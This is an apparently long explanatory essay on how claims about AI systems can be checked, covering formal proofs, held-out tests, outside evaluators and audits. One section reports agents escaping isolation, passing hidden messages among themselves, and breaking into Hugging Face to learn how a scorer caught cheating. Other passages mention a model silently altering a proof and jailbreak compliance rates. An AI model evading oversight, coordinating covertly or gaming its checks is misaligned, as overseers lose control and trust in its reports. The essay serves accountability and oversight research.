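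The parties can also disagree about what the famous problem asks. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

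After the physicists released the Lean code, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved the wrong kind of existence. The Clay Institute's description of the problem rules out proofs that only show some limit exists, unless they also establish important properties of that limit. Anyone can look up this exclusion, which long predates OpenAI's claim. Deciding whether it applies to OpenAI's theorem takes an expert, and running the code again wouldn't help either side. Because Woit's post is an angry attack on hype, a second expert opinion would be useful.

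### Seventeen million lines in one day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he said he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, and no conventional paper came with it. Anthropic had held its initial public offering the day before, so by Goldman's test of interests, outsiders had good reason to doubt the announcement.

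A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement being proved was Mathlib's, not Alpöge's, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and extracted the same raw proof from it. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written by different programmers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, provided standard set theory is sound.

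*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and commands for repeating the verification. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on a large machine, so a university or anyone who rents a server can run it. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but a sceptic who objects to that could run the same commands without it. The page lists checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, so people can confirm they are testing the same proof. It also reports that older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, and that a newer version of one of them accepted it.

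On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and that at least two years must pass before the institute considers a prize. The listing therefore isn't a sign that the institute doubts the logic. Mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true, and they can't yet learn that from a proof this long.

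Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The draft may be more instructive than Alpöge's code, but outsiders won't know until specialists have read it.

The certificate is excellent evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but almost no evidence about how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end. His announcement didn't name the version of Claude. Someone could accept the theorem and still reject the capability claim, because the only evidence for that claim is Alpöge's account.

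### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

OpenAI had announced its own Millennium Prize result on 8 September, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI said its model had constructed a flow that starts smooth but stops being smooth after a finite time. It released a long paper and, separately, a Lean proof.

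Readers might assume that the Lean code confirms the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why it doesn't. Their simplest example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the model to turn this argument into Lean. The model quietly used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

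Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean version is weaker. Another estimate differs in both content and proof. They say that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other and that the Lean code supports only the theorem, but they don't say that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs.

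They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out comparing one paper with one piece of code, as they did.

The Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. By late November many people considered the result credible, but it had no formal recognition, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

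### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an internal model with all 722. The next day the company withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 others.

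Lean would have rejected the faulty argument, but much of the release had no Lean proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had one after the withdrawals. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first. That would have been fairer to readers, who can't easily tell from a headline about hundreds of results which ones a computer has checked.

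The release also supports the claim that the model can solve open problems with little help. The failures matter as much as the successes in judging that claim, and OpenAI, to its credit, published the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for roughly one in eleven.

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Sutherland thought people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. That's the right standard for a claim about a model, even if every proof is correct.

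An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study had asked for those details. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the group as independent but says that OpenAI formed it, so a critic may want to know how OpenAI chose its members. Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but Mediafax reports that the group said its advice was not an endorsement of the results.

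A proof checker can't resolve every dispute about AI proofs, because many mathematicians object less to the proofs than to how companies announce them. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 signed a joint statement criticising OpenAI for publishing the Navier–Stokes result without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

### Keeping the problems secret

Most capability claims aren't theorems, so the evidence for them is usually a test score. A high score means little if the model was trained on the answers. Held-out tests are meant to prevent this.

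FrontierMath shows how such a test can lose people's trust even when nobody has proved cheating. The research organisation Epoch AI released this collection of very hard, original mathematics problems in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch said its contract had stopped it from disclosing this sooner, and admitted it should have pushed harder for openness. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept that promise.

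To address this, Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and ran its own tests. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing time, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

A held-out set can reveal a leak because a model that has memorised answers will do worse on problems it hasn't seen. Suppose a model solves 40% of 250 problems that its developer could read and 20% of 50 that it couldn't. The standard error of the gap is:

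√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 250 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.065

The gap of 20 percentage points is about three times that, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. If the model had solved 30% of the hidden problems, the gap could easily be due to chance. Fifty problems are enough to detect blatant memorisation but could miss a modest advantage. The comparison also assumes that the hidden problems are no harder than the rest.

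Even with a proper held-out set, the parties must trust the organisation that holds the problems to keep them secret and to have the right answers. If the model runs on its developer's servers, they must also trust the developer not to keep the problems, because it receives every one as soon as the test begins. Testers can either use each problem only once or insist on a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the problems.

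### Publishing the answers before anyone can read them

In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an alphabetical jumble of letters, and he revealed the sentence two years later. Nobody could steal the idea in the meantime, and Hooke couldn't change it. Commit-and-reveal does the same with encryption:

1. The people who set the problems encrypt their answers and publish the locked file.
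2. Solvers work on the problems until a fixed date.
3. The setters publish the key, and anyone can confirm that it opens the original file.

This prevents the setters from changing an answer to suit a favourite or embarrass a rival. It doesn't stop them from leaking the key.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians used this method for the First Proof challenge. They posted ten questions from their own unpublished research, so a model couldn't simply find the solutions in published papers. They also posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had tried all ten questions with an internal model, and that it is hard to judge whether such proofs are correct without expert review. It first thought six of its attempts were probably right, but changed its mind about one after the question setters and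 other mathematicians commented.

Encryption protected the answers, but people still had to mark the proofs, because a correct proof may be very different from the setters' own. The procedure also couldn't rule out human help. A week is long enough for a company to have mathematicians choose between several attempts or suggest that the model try again. A shorter deadline or an independent person running the model would make this harder.

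Solvers can commit to answers as well. A developer that publishes a checksum of its solutions before the answer key comes out can later prove that it didn't copy them from the key. It should publish only one checksum, because a developer that commits to 50 different answers can reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

### Marking your own examination

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators marked the Google model's proofs. OpenAI, which announced its result first, hired three former medallists to mark its model's proofs.

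The cut-off for gold was also 35, so OpenAI's model would have missed it if an official marker had taken a single point from its proofs. Markers whom the company chose and paid had a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to let a vague step pass. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the proofs so other mathematicians could look for errors. Readers who could follow the proofs didn't have to trust the markers, but most people couldn't follow them, and for those people Google's score was better evidence.

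Official marking covers only the finished work. The Olympiad's president said that the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. To verify those claims, the organisers would need an observer present when the model runs. Mixing the model's proofs with students' scripts, all without names, would also prevent markers from grading the model more leniently or harshly.

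### A trial that both camps could cite

Some claims are about what people can do with AI. For example, the dispute over biological weapons is partly about whether a chatbot helps an untrained person do laboratory work. A model's score on written questions can't settle that. The direct test is to give AI to some randomly chosen novices and compare them with novices who don't have it.

Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, but researchers can still measure a dozen outcomes and emphasise the one they like. If they tested five outcomes on which AI had no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%, assuming the tests were independent. Preregistration limits this problem by having researchers publish the main outcome, the number of participants and the planned analysis before collecting data, so neither camp can choose the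 main outcome after seeing the results.

In a preregistered trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus in a laboratory. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was finishing the core set of tasks, which 4 of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

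People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that the AI group did no better on the outcome everyone had agreed to watch. Their opponents can reply that nine successes are too few to show much. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

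The preregistered result supports the first camp more, but the second is right that it doesn't rule out a considerable effect. The fairest summary is that mid-2025 models didn't turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but may have helped somewhat with individual steps. The trial provides no direct evidence about later models, which may give better advice, or about trained biologists, who might make better use of it. Anyone who cites the trial in an argument about current systems needs a separate reason to think the difference between the models doesn't matter.

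Outsiders can compare the published plan with the report, but they have to trust the researchers' records, because repeating the experiment takes a laboratory and many weeks. The parties could ask for the anonymised data and for a second team to run the next trial. They should also use more participants or easier tasks, since a test that almost everybody fails can't show a difference between the groups.

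### Who discovered what

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes work as described. Those tests wouldn't show whether Claude had the idea itself, developed one it was given or repeated what the group had told it.

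To find out, an outsider would need a dated log of everything people typed into the model, the files and websites it could open, its replies, and what people selected or corrected. In a paper on an open problem in algebraic geometry, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that such labelling takes time and that the boundary isn't always clear, since someone has to write the prompt and choose the output. That's a reasonable objection for everyday research, but a company that advertises a discovery as its model's own should accept the extra work.

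Anyone checking a log also needs to search the literature. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Bloom's website listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. Emailing him would have exposed the mistake, even if the transcript alone did not. Weil's post is no longer online.

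The Navier–Stokes result led to a harder dispute over credit. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer using the approach he and Alpöge had been pursuing with OpenAI's Codex and with Claude. OpenAI says it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close. Some critics accuse it of using unpublished work that mathematicians had entered into its tools, which it strongly denies. A full log of the run would show whether anyone had suggested the approach to the model. Checking whether the model had learned it in training would instead require OpenAI's training data and its records of how it used customers' conversations.

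Researchers can protect themselves by publishing a checksum of their notes each week, which keeps the notes themselves private. If a dispute arises, they can reveal the notes to prove that they had the idea by that date. The checksum can't prove that a company took the idea, since two groups may reach it independently, but it can disprove a claim that the researchers wrote their notes after the company's announcement.

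## Testing models that only their developer can open

Many disputes about frontier models depend on records that only the developer holds. An outsider can buy access to the finished product, but can't see the training data, the versions the company saved during training, or what the model does inside the company's own systems. The developer decides who may look at these, for how long, and what they may say afterwards, which gives it an advantage over the other side in a dispute.

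Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The usual compromise is to let an outside evaluator see the evidence and publish conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the developer doesn't control the evaluator.

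### Seven terms to check

The agreement between the developer and the tester usually shows how much control the developer has. A reader should look for answers to seven questions before giving the findings much weight.

- How much can the evaluator see? The Decoder summarises what METR thinks a thorough investigation of an incident needs. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.
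- How long does the evaluator have? Someone with two days can only ask for the files she already knows about.
- Who pays? Shares in the developer and other business with it matter as much as the fee.
- Who decides whether to publish? If the developer can block a report, the public will mostly see the reassuring ones.
- Who can remove passages, and may the evaluator say so? When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, it read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to remove. Ordinary readers can't do that for themselves.
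- What happens after an adverse finding? The developer might have to delay a release, or might simply not invite the evaluator back.
- Who can change employers? An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be kind to it. But many of the people with the right skills have already worked at one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Disclosure and a waiting period are more realistic than a ban, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists both among its protocols.

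### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The models got around their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published the same day as OpenAI's account.

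Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with an impossible task, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's programs can't be hacked in the way the exercise demands. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret text that proves success, but they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get the text. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

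The investigators had unusually good evidence for this. They read the messages, questioned nine OpenAI researchers, and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This search could easily miss agents that had only planned or encouraged the attack. The investigators said their evidence was incomplete, and for their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board.

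The evaluators also estimated how much was still missing by taking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it, since some had gaps. Other evaluators should copy this check whenever a developer keeps two records of the same events, because anyone hiding an episode would have to remember to remove it from both.

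OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs, and a later episode in which agents compromised its infrastructure. The last exclusion weakened the evidence about the attack. Agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the message store by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July, so the agents could have altered them first. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the agents had little reason to do it, but they had no transcripts from those days and couldn't check.

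Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the attackers were instances of the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. In future, a developer could let investigators use a rival developer's model on a secure machine, so that they don't have to rely on a model related to the one they are investigating.

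METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important, and they report no important removals beyond those marked in the text. They also acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but if this concern made them more lenient, the unfavourable findings deserve more confidence than the absence of further criticism.

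METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it, and depended on OpenAI for any future access. American air accident investigators, by contrast, can demand evidence by law, and the airline doesn't edit their report.

### Testing by governments and by rivals

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need developers' fees, and it has enough staff to build its own tests. It and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. But the institute is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand access to a model. It doesn't certify models as safe, and developers still decide whether to release them. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating, although it would then have to explain why to the government and the press.

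A competitor has the skill to test a model and no wish to make it look good. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. For Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, including by giving instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one of its tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

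Praise from a rival is surprising, so Anthropic's favorable findings on OpenAI's o3 are stronger evidence than its criticisms of OpenAI's other models, though OpenAI could rerun the tests behind those criticisms and object. Rivals may also go easy on each other, since each knows the other is about to publish too.

The companies had little at stake in the exercise. Both tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI (2025) noted that it had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. An adverse finding about an old model harms its developer much less than one about a model it hopes to release soon. Developers are unlikely to show competitors their unreleased models, so this format can't replace outside evaluators, but it can show whether a rival's tests catch something that a company's own tests miss.

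### What came of the September promises

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September they and other technology executives signed the White House accord, which encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. The accord is voluntary, and the quoted phrase doesn't specify what the auditor should be able to see.

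Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October it said that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that they have company laptops and desks, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to be as open with them as with colleagues. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require it to omit certain kinds of information agreed beforehand, such as sensitive customer data. METR may tell readers when it has omitted something.

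Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR, which is alone in the top of the three tiers Elbadil describes. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Accenture raises a different concern, because it sells Anthropic's technology to other companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation directly, that the two have run a joint business group since 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for independence bar evaluators from holding its shares. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the partners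 running the joint business would be reluctant to publish a damning report.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors on different terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the most detailed published agreement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

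| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people, no end date announced | Six people, four months | On site for six weeks |
| What they can see | Transcripts and messages from one incident | Much of what an employee sees | Agreed models, periods and claims | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
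| Whom they can question | Researchers on the incident | Staff in general | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the developer can remove | Any non-public information | Kinds of information agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Not stated in the announcements |

METR will also return to OpenAI to study the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks), and it can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, examines the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. That is fair, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

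Critics immediately said that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but readers can check most of the terms in the assessors' own announcements.

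The restrictions on talking to staff probably matter most, because an employee can mention something an evaluator wouldn't have known to look for in documents. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the Apollo team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which would put off most people with a complaint. OpenAI also fired three employees in October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings may make staff more cautious either way.

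Apollo negotiated some protection. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce that promise, though a report with a long list of refusals would embarrass the company.

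Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI may have met its commitment under the accord but hasn't kept Altman's promise. The published terms support his conclusion, though they are still a big improvement on two days in July.

### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI could both end these arrangements, and nobody could take them to court over the accord. Two states have passed laws that go further. Illinois's requires annual audits of frontier developers, and California's provides for a register of AI auditors. A developer with a duty to be audited can't end the scrutiny when it chooses. But developers replace their best models every few months, so an annual audit may describe a system that customers no longer use. A register lets the public see who the auditors are and could give the state a way to exclude bad ones, but it doesn't give auditors access to the models.

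Since January 2026, California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it hardly used them. The European Union has more power over access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, evaluate them itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine developers that refuse access.

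Litigation is another way to get evidence without the developer's invitation, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that its invited assessors can't read. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of OpenAI's November announcement, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. He is a party to the case, so his count may be too high.

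### American tests of Chinese models

Sometimes people distrust a tester because it belongs to one side. In September 2025 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the centre compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, as part of President Trump's plan for AI. NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the Chinese models were behind in performance, cost, security and adoption.

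BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that, in security tests, attackers were 12 times more likely to hijack agents based on one DeepSeek model than agents based on American ones. When the testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

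A Chinese reader has obvious reasons to be suspicious. The Commerce Department, which runs the centre, also promotes American technology. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the Commerce Secretary called relying on such models "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre also chose the benchmarks and the rival models. Its later move under closer White House control is unlikely to have reassured readers abroad.

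DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so sceptics can repeat a test themselves. A laboratory in Beijing or Geneva can download the same model, run the same prompts on its own computers and count how often the model complies. Chance can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%, because even 50 prompts would reveal one that large. If another laboratory got 40%, the two could find the cause by exchanging files and comparing their prompts, jailbreaks and rules for marking an answer as harmful, whatever they thought of each other's governments.

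The American half of the comparison is harder to repeat, because GPT-5 and Claude run on their developers' servers, and the developers can change or withdraw them. The centre's comparison did include one American model that anyone can download, OpenAI's gpt-oss. A sceptic should start with that model, since she can test it and DeepSeek's models on equal terms. Her results would also show whether the problem lies with DeepSeek or with downloadable models in general. A January 2025 test by the American company Cisco suggests that this distinction matters. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of Cisco's 50 harmful prompts, but Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 also failed to block 96%.

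Rerunning the tests is not enough to settle some of the other findings. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to use the model needs to know which. One American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but that depends on prices, which change. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Other laboratories can repeat the count, but someone first has to decide what qualifies as a narrative, and a Chinese tester could draw up a matching list of American narratives. No test of the weights can settle whether any of this makes the models a threat to national security, which is a claim about risk.

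### Who should pay, and a trial in Gujarat

Money affects most of the seven terms, because an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to accept bad terms on this one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to have an outside pollution audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial of a different system with 473 plants. They left 240 under the old rules. For the other 233 they changed several things at once:

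- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Engineers returned to some plants without warning and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better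 people.

A legal duty to undergo audits may not be enough. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet they were worthless for most of the offending plants. Developers in Illinois will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat if they choose and pay their own auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which one did the most good. Central payment might have achieved little without the surprise visits. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's intentions. An engineer can catch a false reading with a second instrument, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a transcript shows deception. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign at random, while so few groups can test AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned to METR, partly for that reason.

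| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The money is available at once, and the party that benefits bears the cost | The evaluator wants to be hired again | Accenture at Anthropic |
| The state | The evaluator doesn't need the developer's business | A government can cut the budget or want a particular answer | The UK's AI Security Institute |
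| A pooled fund | No single developer can reward or punish an evaluator | Someone has to run the fund, and contributors may try to influence them | None yet on Gujarat's model |

METR's finances have some of the advantages of a pool. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse developers' money. But this will not reassure a sceptic who thinks AI safety donors want alarming results, and nobody assigns METR to a developer that doesn't want it.

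A pooled fund would suit a dispute in which each side distrusts evaluators paid by the other. Every large developer would pay a levy in proportion to its spending on computing, and a board with members from both sides would choose evaluators from an approved list, at random where more than one group is qualified. The fund would also pay a second team to repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests. The sample needn't be large. If an evaluator had skewed one result in ten, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one skewed result. The second team would need the same access as the first, so the agreement with the developer has to provide for both from the start.

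## Letting later events decide through bets and forecasts

Opponents who can't agree on who should inspect a developer's systems can sometimes wait and see who was right. If one side expects an event by a certain date and the other doesn't, they can bet on it. The outcome then settles most of what a judge would otherwise have to decide. Someone still has to read the resolution rule and decide whether the event happened, and many bets go wrong at that point.

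### How a bet turns a disagreement into a price

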